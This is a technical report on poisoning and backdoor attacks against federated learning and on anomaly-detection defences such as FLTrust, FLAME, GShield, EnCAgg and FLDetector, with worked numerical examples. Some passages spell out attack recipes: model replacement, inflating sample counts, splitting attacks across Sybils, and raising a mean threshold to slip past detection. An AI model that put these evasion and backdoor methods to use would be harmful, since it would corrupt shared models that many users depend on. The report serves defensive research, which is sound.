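# Client-side and data-side anomaly detection against poisoning in federated learning

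## How federated learning can be poisoned, and what a detector can see

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model update to a central server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method at Google for data that people have good reason not to upload, such as typed text and photos. The method soon reached ordinary phones, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among its applications.

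In federated learning, the server never receives the training data, so it cannot check it. A malicious client, or someone who feeds bad data to an honest client, can therefore corrupt the shared model, which is called poisoning. One family of defences is anomaly detection, which looks for departures from the usual pattern. A detector can examine the clients, through the updates they send and the traces their connections leave, or it can examine the training samples themselves. Much of the difficulty is that both approaches need information that federated learning was designed to keep private.

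### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current weights to them (the weights are the numbers that make up the model). Each selected client then trains locally. It splits its samples into small batches, passes over them one or more times, and after each batch moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. When it has finished, it uploads the new weights. Finally the server averages what it has received, and clients with more samples count for more:

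$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of samples it trained on, and $n$ is the total number of samples across the clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues named this method federated averaging. Some systems upload the change in the weights instead of the new weights, but the result is the same because every client in the round starts from the same weights. Avent and colleagues roughly estimate that a typical application on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

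That common starting point matters because averaging can fail without it. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged each pair. The average beat both models when they had started from the same weights, but was far worse than either when they had started from different random weights. A shared start also makes honest updates comparable with one another, which a detector that searches for odd updates depends on.

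With this formula, one client can override the others. Suppose a model weight is currently 0.50 and five clients hold 100 samples each, so each counts for a fifth of the average. Four honest clients return 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62. If the fifth also returned 0.60, the new value would be 0.60. If it returns −1.40 instead, the new value is (2.40 − 1.40) / 5 = 0.20, so the weight falls even though four of the five clients raised it.

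An attacker who can guess the sum of the honest values (2.40 here) can make the average equal any target $T$ by sending $5T - 2.40$. Late in training the sum is easy to guess, because honest clients barely change the model and their values all lie close to the current one, which the server has just broadcast. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe this as model replacement, in which the attacker's update cancels the honest ones and replaces the global model with one the attacker chose.

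An attacker can also distort the average by overstating its sample count. Suppose the fifth client returns a mild 0.10. With its true count of 100 samples, the average is 0.50 and the round has achieved nothing. If the client claims 600 samples, the same update gets six tenths of the total weight and the average falls to 0.30. The server cannot check the count because it never receives the samples. Raj P V and colleagues mention participants who pass off a small dataset as a large one, though their aim is to collect larger rewards.

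### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning corrupts the training samples or their labels but leaves the training procedure unchanged. The crudest version is label flipping. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of handwritten digits, where the attacker relabels images of a 1 as a 7 and the model learns to confuse the two. A more careful attacker keeps every label correct and alters the samples too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the model treats them internally like samples of another class. Checking the labels does not detect these "clean-label" samples.

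In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly instead of the data. The −1.40 above is almost certainly an example, since ordinary training on plausible data would be very unlikely to produce it. The attacker can enlarge an update, reverse its sign, or search for the most harmful update that still resembles an honest one. Liang and colleagues regard model poisoning as the more serious threat because data poisoning also ends in altered weights, so an attacker who can write the weights has at least as much freedom. They cite an experiment by Baruch and colleagues in which a digit-recognition model was ruined when 15% of the clients were malicious. However, a model poisoner has to control the software that trains the model and uploads the update, while a data poisoner only needs access to the samples.

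An attacker can plant a backdoor by either route. The backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a feature the attacker chose, and then it gives the attacker's answer. For example, an image classifier might label every photograph correctly except those with a small yellow square in one corner. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal, so a routine test of the model doesn't reveal the backdoor. An untargeted attack aims only to degrade the model or stop it converging, so its effects are easier to notice.

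### Three culprits

In the simplest case, an attacker controls a participating device, called a malicious client. The attacker can poison the device's data, its update or both, and can lie about anything else the device reports.

A single attacker may also run several false clients, known as Sybils, and split the attack among them. If the attacker in the example wants an average of 0.35 and acts alone against four honest clients, it has to send −0.65, which has the wrong sign and stands out. With four identities, each can send 0.10, and the average is (2.40 + 0.40) / 8 = 0.35, so no single update is as extreme. Four identical updates are also suspicious, but a detector can find them only by comparing clients with each other. Backdoor attacks can be split in the same way. Liang and colleagues describe an attack by Xie and colleagues in which each client plants only a fragment of the trigger.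 It succeeded more often than an attack with one undivided trigger.

The third culprit, a malicious data supplier, takes no part in training. For example, a hospital might buy labelled scans from a contractor who has tampered with some of them, or a company might gather text from web pages that anyone can edit. The client is honest and follows the protocol, but it unknowingly uploads a harmful update. Liang and colleagues' definition of data poisoning allows for this case, since it includes clients that use poisoned data "either actively or passively". ProtegoFed, a method for screening samples across many clients, addresses it.

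Which kind of detection is useful depends largely on who the attacker is. A check of the samples normally has to run on the client's own device. A malicious client will skip it or report a clean result, so the check mainly helps an honest client with a bad supplier, who has every reason to run it properly. Detection at the server works less well in that case. The server may well flag the hospital's update as odd, but it then excludes the victim and all its good data, while the contractor goes on to supply somebody else.

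### Client-side and data-side detection

The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) follows a 2023 paper by Gao and colleagues in dividing anomaly detection into client and data anomaly detection. It lists IP addresses, user IDs, timestamps and model updates as the signals for client detection. Data detection examines the training samples.

The division is useful, but Li and colleagues support it with uneven evidence. They illustrate the client side with an autoencoder and a spectral detector. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, which it does badly when the input is unfamiliar. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) describes one that runs at the server on the weight updates. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2022)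 explains that a spectral detector reduces each update to a few dimensions, in which poisoned updates should lie apart from honest ones. Both examples work on updates, so neither shows what an IP address or a timestamp contributes.

The evidence for data-side detection is weaker still. The examples come from malware detection and time-series analysis on centralised data, where one party holds every sample and can compare any of them with all the rest. In a federation, each client has only its own data, which may be limited and unusual, and the examples do not show whether a method that works on the full dataset would work on one client's share.

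Other surveys divide the subject differently. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use "anomaly detection" for methods that look for outlying updates, for instance by clustering updates by the angle between them. Raj P V and colleagues group defences by the stage at which they act: on the training data, the local updates, the global model or the server's coordination.

In this report, "client-side" and "data-side" describe what a detector examines, not where it runs. Client-side detection examines clients and usually runs on the server, while data-side detection examines samples and, in federated learning, usually runs on the client's device. Some papers instead use "client-side" for any defence that participants run on their own machines, and Li and colleagues themselves discuss such defences. Readers therefore have to check which meaning applies in each paper.

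### Who can see what

No party in a federation can see everything, and three privacy technologies further limit what the parties can see. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects training data because anyone with a single update can sometimes reconstruct training samples from it (gradient inversion). Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to a result so that the result reveals little about any one person or record. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a machine that can prove to others which code it runs.

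The table combines the threat models of Avent et al. and Raj P V et al. with what an internet provider can see of an ordinary encrypted connection.

| | Training samples | Model updates | Communication metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | None | Every client's update in every round; only the sum under secure aggregation | IP address, time of connection and any user or device identifier, unless a relay removes them |
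| Client | Its own | Its own, plus the shared model in the rounds it joins | Its own |
| Network operator | None | None if the connection uses encryption; otherwise all that pass through | IP addresses, times and amount of traffic; identifiers inside an encrypted message stay hidden |

The middle column shows why secure aggregation makes client-side detection harder. In the five-client example, the server would receive only the total, 1.00, and not the fifth client's −1.40. Somebody might notice that the total is low, but couldn't trace it to the fifth client from the total alone.

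Metadata may also be unavailable to a detector, because a system's designer may remove it to protect privacy. The server can average updates without knowing where they came from. McMahan and colleagues therefore point out that clients can send updates without identifying metadata, through a trusted third party or a mix network such as Tor, which hides a message's origin. A detector that relies on IP addresses would not work in such a system.

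How much a server can learn about a client also depends on the type of federation. In a cross-silo federation, a few known organisations such as hospitals or banks train together, while a cross-device federation uses a very large number of personal devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical numbers at 2 to 100 clients for cross-silo and up to ten billion for cross-device. Cross-silo clients are identified and may take part in every round, so the server can keep a record of how each one behaves. In the cross-device setting, the server does not address clients by identifier and a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, so the server has no record of past behaviour for most clients in any round.

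*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a paper on secure aggregation, adds that cross-silo federations usually have better data, which comes from trusted institutions. This offers some reassurance against malicious clients and Sybils, but much less against a malicious data supplier, since a trustworthy hospital can still buy poisoned scans.

### Detection and robust aggregation

Robust aggregation is an alternative to detection that combines the updates so that outliers have little influence, without having to identify the malicious clients. The simplest version replaces the average with the median. In the example, the five values in order are −1.40, 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62, and the median is 0.60, so the bad update has no effect. Flagging the fifth client and averaging the other four also gives 0.60.

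A detector flags particular clients, which the operator can then investigate or bar from later rounds. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* presents this as an advantage of detection, and reports better results for its autoencoder than for the robust methods it tested. Taking the median doesn't identify the attacker, who can try again in the next round, but it also cannot flag an honest client by mistake. Because a detector can, its false positive rate, the share of honest clients that it flags, is one of the main things to check.

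Robust aggregation also fails when there are enough attackers. With four Sybils at 0.10 against the four honest clients, the median falls halfway between 0.10 and 0.58, at 0.34, which is slightly worse than the plain average of 0.35. A detector that treats the majority as normal has a similar problem.

Both approaches rely on honest updates resembling each other, but in federated learning they often do not. Client datasets are typically non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), since each reflects one user's habits or one hospital's patients rather than a fair sample of all the data. In the IID case, as McMahan and colleagues define it, a client's error on its own data equals, on average, the error over everyone's data. Without that condition, a client's error can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error. The client that returned 0.10 may be an attacker, or it may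 be a children's hospital among four hospitals for adults. In either case, the median ignores its update and a detector that uses only distance flags it.

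## Scoring model updates within a single round

The attacker and the children's hospital both returned 0.10, so no one could distinguish them using that one weight. Real updates contain thousands or millions of weights, which give a detector much more to compare. Single-round detectors use what the server has at the end of a round: the clients' updates, the global model they all started from and, in some methods, a reference the server prepared beforehand.

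Most methods that score model updates within a single round follow the same steps. The server chooses which features of each update to examine, condenses them into a smaller set of numbers, computes a score for each client and compares it with a threshold. It then excludes clients whose scores are beyond the threshold or gives them less weight in the average.

The choice of features determines which attacks can be detected. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It exposes a client that has multiplied its update by 50, but not one that has reversed every sign, because reversal leaves the length unchanged. Comparing directions exposes the reversal, usually through cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites, whatever their lengths. Some detectors use only the last layer,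 which turns the model's internal features into an answer, because wrong labels have a clear effect on the weights there. Using a random subset of the weights takes the least computation. It works when an attack alters the whole model, but it can miss an attack confined to a few weights.

Even a subset of an update's parameters may contain thousands of values, and with that many dimensions, honest updates tend to lie far from each other as well as from poisoned ones. Compression keeps the main ways in which updates vary and discards the rest, which usually makes poisoned updates easier to separate. But an attacker can hide malicious changes in the discarded part, because the detector ignores it.

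Exclusion removes an attacker completely, but an honest client loses its whole contribution if the detector is wrong. Down-weighting reduces that loss but lets a little of the attack through.

### Reconstruction error

*Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* scores each client by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs that client's weights. The server trains the autoencoder on weights it collected before detection began. The early rounds must be mostly clean, because an autoencoder trained on many poisoned updates would learn to reconstruct those too.

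In each later round the server passes client $k$'s weights $w^k$ through the autoencoder, obtains the rebuilt version $\tilde{w}^k$ and computes the squared distance between them:

$$\mathrm{Err}_k = \lVert w^k - \tilde{w}^k \rVert^2$$

It turns this error into an anomaly score by comparing it with the smallest error in the round:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + \mathrm{Err}_k}{1 + \min_j \mathrm{Err}_j}$$

The best-rebuilt client scores 1 and everyone else scores at least that. Finally, the server replaces the usual share $n_k/n$ in the average with

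$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

where $n_k$ is again the client's sample count and $L$ is a constant that sets how sharply a high score reduces the weight. Suppose five clients have equal sample counts, their errors are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0, and $L = 2$.

| Client | Error | Anomaly score $A$ | $A^{-2}$ | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.6% |
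| 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.6% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.17 | 0.73 | 20.3% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The fifth client gets about 1.1% of the weight instead of 20%. If it is the attacker that returned −1.40 while the others returned about 0.60, the weighted average is about 0.58, compared with 0.20 under plain averaging.

Dividing by the smallest error in the formula makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the shares, because the divisor cancels from the numerator and denominator. The added 1 makes the scores less sensitive to differences between clients when all the errors are small. For example, a client with an error of 0.05 gets only about 9% less weight than one with an error of 0.002, though its error is 25 times as large. The detector therefore works well only if poisoned updates have large absolute errors.

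The choice of $L$ also depends on how unequal the sample counts are, and the paper recommends a large value when one client holds much of the data. If the fifth client claims 600 samples against 100 for each of the others, its share at $L = 2$ rises to 6.3%. Raising $L$ to 4 cuts that share to 0.3%, but it also reduces the share of the honest client with an error of 0.4 to 16.5%, while the two clients with the lowest reconstruction errors get more than 30% each.

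The test used FEMNIST, a set of 801,074 handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 writers. Each writer was a client, with 229 samples on average, so the data were non-IID. Twenty writers took part in each round, and 30% of them behaved abnormally by flipping the signs of their weights, adding random noise, or training by gradient ascent, which increases the model's error. The autoencoder received 3,000 randomly chosen weights, about a third of those in the last convolutional layer.

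Under sign-flipping, the detector improved accuracy by at least 10% over the geometric median, the best robust aggregation rule in the comparison. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A variant that excluded every client with an above-average score almost matched the accuracy of plain averaging with no attackers.

However, these crude attacks disturb the whole model, so almost any sample of the weights would reveal them. The experiment included no backdoors, and this detector would have missed an attacker who altered only the layers after the last convolutional layer.

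### Where to put the threshold

The variant with exclusion needs a threshold, and the paper proposes the mean or the median of the round's anomaly scores. In the example, the mean error is 6.1 / 5 = 1.22, and only the fifth client exceeds it. (Comparing the scores with their own mean gives the same verdict, because the score rises in a straight line with the error.)

Now suppose the fifth client is also honest and has an error of 0.2. The mean falls to 0.26, so the detector flags the clients with errors of 0.3 and 0.4, even though all five are honest. Unless all the errors are equal, it will flag at least one honest client in every round without an attacker, because some client is always above the mean. Using the median is no better. With 20 clients and no ties, it always flags ten, so even if it catches six attackers, it also removes four honest clients. Down-weighting does less damage here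 because the clients with errors of 0.3 and 0.4 would keep 18.6% and 16.0% of the weight.

An attacker with two identities can also exploit the mean by sacrificing one of them. If the errors are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 and 100, the mean is 21.1 and the detector flags only the last client. The client with an error of 5.0 passes, although the same error stood out clearly before. Using the median instead would have flagged both clients.

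The same five researchers kept the mean threshold in their next version, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). They argue that attackers cannot know the threshold in advance because the server computes it only after all the updates have arrived. That is true, but an attacker can push the threshold upwards without knowing it.

The main change was how the detector is trained. The server centrally trains a model of the same kind on a public dataset, records the weights after each step, and trains a variational autoencoder on these records instead of on earlier updates from clients. This type of autoencoder maps each input to a probability distribution over compressed versions and rebuilds the input from a random draw from that distribution. The method no longer needs clean early rounds, but it does need clean public data that resemble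 the clients' data. In the experiments, Li and colleagues used the benchmarks' own test sets as the public data, which is probably a closer match than the data available to most real servers.

The researchers tested the detector on two sets of handwritten characters (MNIST and FEMNIST) and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. Each round had 100 clients, of which 30 or 50 were attackers in the noise and sign-flipping tests and 20 or 30 in the backdoor tests. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged clients that were attackers, and reaches 1 only if there are no mistakes. The score was 1.00 for noise on all three datasets and 0.97 to 1.00 for sign-flipping. For backdoors it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.93 on Sentiment140 and 0.87 on FEMNIST. A detector would score 0.87 if it caught all 30 attackers but also flagged nine of the 70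 honest clients.

The results with 50 attackers show an advantage of an outside reference. If 50 honest clients have errors near 0.3 and 50 attackers have errors near 5.0, the mean of 2.65 still separates them, even without an honest majority. Li and colleagues also ran the method with only honest clients and found a negligible loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the five-client example, because although the mean threshold must have excluded some of the 100 clients in every round, a model can usually spare a few clients if others hold similar data. Overall accuracy does not reliably show how the method affects clients whose data nobody else has.

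Both versions rest on the argument that attackers can't do much harm without making alterations large enough to spot easily. For a simple linear model, Li and colleagues derive that the damage depends on the size of the alteration and on the share of the average that the attackers control. But an alteration that is small compared with the natural differences between honest clients can still do serious damage when many attackers push in the same direction round after round.

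### Clusters and principal components

A server with no clean reference can still compare the updates with each other. *FLAME* (2021), a defence against backdoors, begins with the cosine distance between every pair of returned models, groups the models by these distances and admits only one group. It then limits the influence of the admitted models. The server takes the median length $S_t$ of all the clients' updates in round $t$ and shortens every admitted update that is longer. If the median is 2, an update of length 10 shrinks to a fifth of its size. After averaging, the server adds random noise with standard deviation

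$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the usual parameters of differential privacy, and smaller values mean more noise. The purpose of the noise here is to blur what is left of a backdoor if a poisoned model has got through the grouping. Tying both the length limit and the noise to $S_t$ lets them shrink as training settles down and honest updates become smaller.

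This design needs an honest majority. Distances alone show that there are two groups but not which is honest, so the server has to trust the larger one. Attackers who outnumber the honest clients can also control the median length.

Principal component analysis can also reveal groups. It finds the directions along which points vary most and describes each point by its position along them. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) applied it to label flipping, which has a narrow effect. With 10% of clients malicious, the model's recall on the attacked class (the share of its samples classified correctly) fell by about six percentage points on the colour-image benchmark CIFAR-10, while the combined change over the eight classes not involved was at most 0.34 points.

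An image classifier has one output node per class. To detect poisoning, the server keeps only the changes in the weights that feed the node of the suspected target class. It standardises these changes, reduces them to two principal components and plots one point per update. If the server does not know which class is under attack, it repeats the analysis for each one.

In the plots, poisoned and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters, even when only 2% of the clients were malicious. But the plots pool updates from rounds 10 to 200. With five of the 50 clients participating in each round, that makes about 950 points, of which about 19 come from the single malicious client in the 2% case. A plot of one round would have shown five points, usually none from the malicious client. Tolpegin and colleagues also gave every client a random share of the same data, so honest updates were unusually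 similar.

The researchers read the plots by eye and set no threshold, so the method has no false positive rate to compare with those of other methods. They coloured the points using their knowledge of which clients were malicious. A server without that knowledge would have two uncoloured clusters and would again have to assume that the larger one is honest.

### Comparison with a trusted reference

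The server can avoid this assumption if it has a small amount of data that it trusts. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a clean "root dataset", by default just 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a client would. The result is an update of its own, $g_0$, against which it can compare each client's update $g_i$. The trust score is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values set to zero:

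$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server then rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights. These weights don't depend on sample counts, so a client gains nothing by misreporting how many samples it has.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest client sends (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the server's update. One attacker sends (−30, −40), which points in exactly the opposite direction, and scores zero. Another sends (0, 50) and scores 0.8 because its direction is roughly similar, but the server shortens this update to (0, 5), so the attacker can influence the result only through its direction. The weighted average is (2.18, 3.91), fairly close to the server's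 own update, whereas plain averaging would have given (−8.67, 4.33).

The experiments covered six datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. Under the untargeted attacks, the error rate was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without attacks. In the backdoor tests, the attack success rate was at most 3%. On a non-IID version of MNIST, the full method had an error rate of 5% or 6%. Without the rule that sets negative scores to zero, the error was 28% even with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, a client that multiplied its update by a large factor raised the error to 94%. A model trained only on the 100 examples in the root dataset had an error rate of 21%, so the root dataset could not replace the clients.

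Because the reference comes from the server, FLTrust does not need an honest majority. On the same non-IID data, it withstood the previously published attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. Against an attack the researchers optimised for FLTrust, it tolerated up to roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset.

The root data must be clean and reasonably representative. *FLTrust* tests the need for representative data by drawing a growing share of the root data from a single class. When that share was 40%, the error on non-IID MNIST was still no more than 8% under any attack. At 80%, two of the attacks raised it to 86% and 90%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the error at that level was 90% even without an attacker, because honest updates no longer pointed in the same direction as the server's. Suitable data is sometimes easy to collect.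 The paper mentions that Google had employees type on Gboard to build such a set. Collecting it is harder for a server that joined a federation because it had no access to representative data.

Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, also start from clean public data but examine the behavior of a client's model instead of its weights. They object that the autoencoder approach needs benign updates, and that enough of these are hard to obtain. In their method, the server trains a reference model on part of the public data. It then runs the data through the model and records the activations (the intermediate outputs) of the last convolutional layer, together with the input and the model's predicted probability. A second model, the auditor, learns what these records look like when training is clean. It is a one-class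 support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single class of examples and marks anything outside as foreign.

When a client's weights arrive, the server loads them into the reference model, runs the held-out public samples through it and lets the auditor judge each record. The percentage that falls outside the boundary is the client's poisoned rate $h_i$. The server excludes the client if $h_i$ exceeds

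$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}} \rvert$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the rates for the reference model itself on the public data it trained on and on the held-out part, and $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the researchers set to 1. Unlike a mean threshold, $P$ doesn't depend on the other clients in the round, so a round with only honest clients can pass without a single flag.

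In a test on heartbeat recordings, $P$ was 25%. Honest clients had rates between 9.7% and 22.1%, and the attacker's rate was 47.7% when it swapped the labels of two classes and at least 96% in the seven other attacks. On movement data from wearable sensors, $P$ was 30%, honest clients stayed below 24%, and the attacker was always above 81%. The separation is wide, but the federation had only three clients, one of them malicious, so the test gives very little evidence of how honest clients would vary in a large federation. Raza and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method cannot detect small amounts of poison and would fail where new classes keep appearing, as with new viruses.

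None of their eight attacks was a backdoor with a trigger. This gap is important because the auditor receives only clean inputs, which do not reveal a backdoor.

### GShield and EnCAgg

More recent detectors combine these ideas and try to loosen their assumptions. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, published in December 2025, address the problem of thresholds that flag someone in every round. Their server takes the last-layer part of each update, computes cosine similarities between clients and splits the clients into two clusters. For the first few rounds, the "safe rounds", it treats the larger and denser cluster as honest and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities within it. From then on it accepts a client if

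$$\frac{\lvert \mathrm{sim}_i - \mu \rvert}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $\mathrm{sim}_i$ is the client's similarity score and $z_\alpha$ a fixed limit. The comparison is with the early rounds, so a later round without attackers need not produce any flags. The method requires no public data, but it does require that the early rounds be free of attackers. A malicious client that takes part from the beginning can help to define what counts as normal.

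The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data, half of whom took part in each round, and between 5% and 25% of the clients flipped labels after the safe rounds. Sameera and colleagues report a gain of 43% to 65% on the attacked class, but these are percentage points from a single setting, the CIC-Darknet2020 network traffic dataset with five safe rounds and 5% malicious clients. Recall on the attacked class was 79.5% with GShield, compared with 14.6% to 36.2% for FLAME and three robust aggregation rules.

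That setting is an odd one to generalise from. When the share of malicious clients doubled to 10%, the four rival methods did much better, with recall between 60.2% and 79.9%, and GShield reached 88.4%. More attackers should not make the task easier, so chance probably affects these numbers considerably. The result with 25% malicious clients is more persuasive. Recall was 76.8% with GShield and below 0.3% with each of the others, so an honest majority is evidently not enough for the older methods when honest clients differ this much.

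The gains were smaller on images. With five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients, recall on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) was 92.3%, compared with 80.5% to 88.8% for the other methods. Longer safe periods did not reliably help. On CIC-Darknet2020 with 25% malicious clients, recall fell to 62.3% with 15 safe rounds.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) requires at least two clients known to be honest, but neither clean early rounds nor an honest majority. The server projects all the updates onto two principal components and groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying within a given radius of each other and leaves isolated points as noise. DBSCAN does not fix the number of groups in advance, so it does not have to split a round of honest clients in two. The server sets the radius from the distances between the known honest clients and treats the group that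 contains them, or lies nearest to them, as honest.

Since DBSCAN joins neighbours of neighbours, attackers could arrange their updates in a chain, with the first close to the honest group and each of the others close to the one before. The server therefore keeps only group members within three radii of a known honest client. It then tries to recover honest clients that were classed as noise. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and a second round of clustering uses these points to connect isolated updates nearby to the group. The server discards the artificial points and takes an unweighted average of the remaining real updates, so false sample counts have no effect here either.

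The tests included two attacks that keep poisoned updates close to honest ones. "Little is Enough", by Baruch and colleagues, shifts updates slightly against the honest average, and Min-Max does as much harm as possible within a limited distance of honest updates. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report for 20 clients. FLGuardian, an earlier method, clusters the updates layer by layer.

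| Method | No attack | Little is Enough, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | Little is Enough, 60% malicious | Min-Max, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

The first row is strong evidence against the claim that an attack must be either harmless or conspicuous. Two malicious clients out of 20, both sending inconspicuous updates, cut the accuracy of plain averaging by about half. FLTrust also does much worse than in its own tests, but it held up against UA-FedRec, an attack designed for news recommendation, with 79.4% at the 60% level.

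EnCAgg is the only method tested whose accuracy barely changes as the share of malicious clients rises from 10% to 60%. However, malicious clients decided in each round whether to attack, so the share of poisoned updates in a round was at most 60% and usually lower. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, in which a server that knows some honest clients averages only their updates, so the results don't show how much EnCAgg improves on that. The generator of artificial points is the most elaborate part of the method but seems to matter least. On a news recommendation dataset, removing it lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while removing the projection to two dimensions lowered it by about 0.7.

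The projection is also the natural target for an attacker who knows the method. Zhang and colleagues built an attack whose updates stay close to the honest group in the two dimensions the server examines and do their damage in all the others. The attack had only a small effect. Accuracy fell from 97.5% with 10% malicious clients to 94.7% with 60%, while no other method in the test exceeded 76.1% with 60%.

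Whether a server can identify two honest clients depends on the federation. A group of hospitals could probably agree on two members they all trust, and those two could take part in every round. In a federation of phones, the operator would have to supply the trusted devices itself and keep giving them data representative of the other clients' data.

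## Comparing a client's updates over time and with other clients

An update can look normal in its own round but suspicious next to earlier ones, so a server can store past updates and check each client against its own history. The children's hospital that returned 0.10, for example, will keep pulling the weight towards the value that suits its patients, whereas an attacker who sends random values will pull it in changing directions. The server can also add up each client's updates and compare the totals across clients, which can help reveal sybils. Their updates may differ in any one round because each sybil trains on a random batch of samples, but over many rounds these random differences partly cancel and the totals point towards their shared goal.

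### Predicting a client's next update

FLDetector (2022) checks whether each client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server predicts each client's model from past models and flags a client whose actual model differs significantly from the prediction over several rounds.

The method treats an update as a gradient, which is the slope of the client's error at the current weights. When the weights move, the gradient changes by an amount that depends on the curvature of the error, so the server predicts client $i$'s next update as

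$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^{t}\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model since then, and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to compute in full, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that approximates its effect from a few recent changes in the weights and gradients.

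The server then measures the distance $d_i^t$ between the predicted and the actual update, divides it by the sum of all the clients' distances in that round, and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds:

$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=t-N+1}^{t} \frac{d_i^r}{\sum_j d_j^r}$$

A high score means the client has repeatedly departed from its own pattern. Suppose the model has one weight, the curvature is 2 for every client, and the global weight has just risen from 0.50 to 0.60.

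| Client | Previous update | Predicted | Actual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital for adults (best value 0.70) | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Children's hospital (best value 0.10) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Attacker who multiplies an update by 10 | 8.00 | 8.20 | 10.00 | 1.80 |
| Attacker who sends random values | −3.00 | −2.80 | 1.50 | 4.30 |
| Client with flipped labels (best value 0.10) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

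The children's hospital passes the consistency check even though its updates have the opposite sign to the adult hospital's, which is an advantage over detectors that use only the distance between clients. But the client with flipped labels also passes, because it trains in the ordinary way and its updates are as predictable as honest ones. Consistency over time is therefore evidence that a client has not tampered with its updates, but much weaker evidence that its data are good.

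The example also assumes that every client has the same curvature. If the children's hospital had a curvature of 3, its update would go from 1.20 to 1.50 while the server predicted 1.40, so it would have a distance of 0.10 despite being honest.

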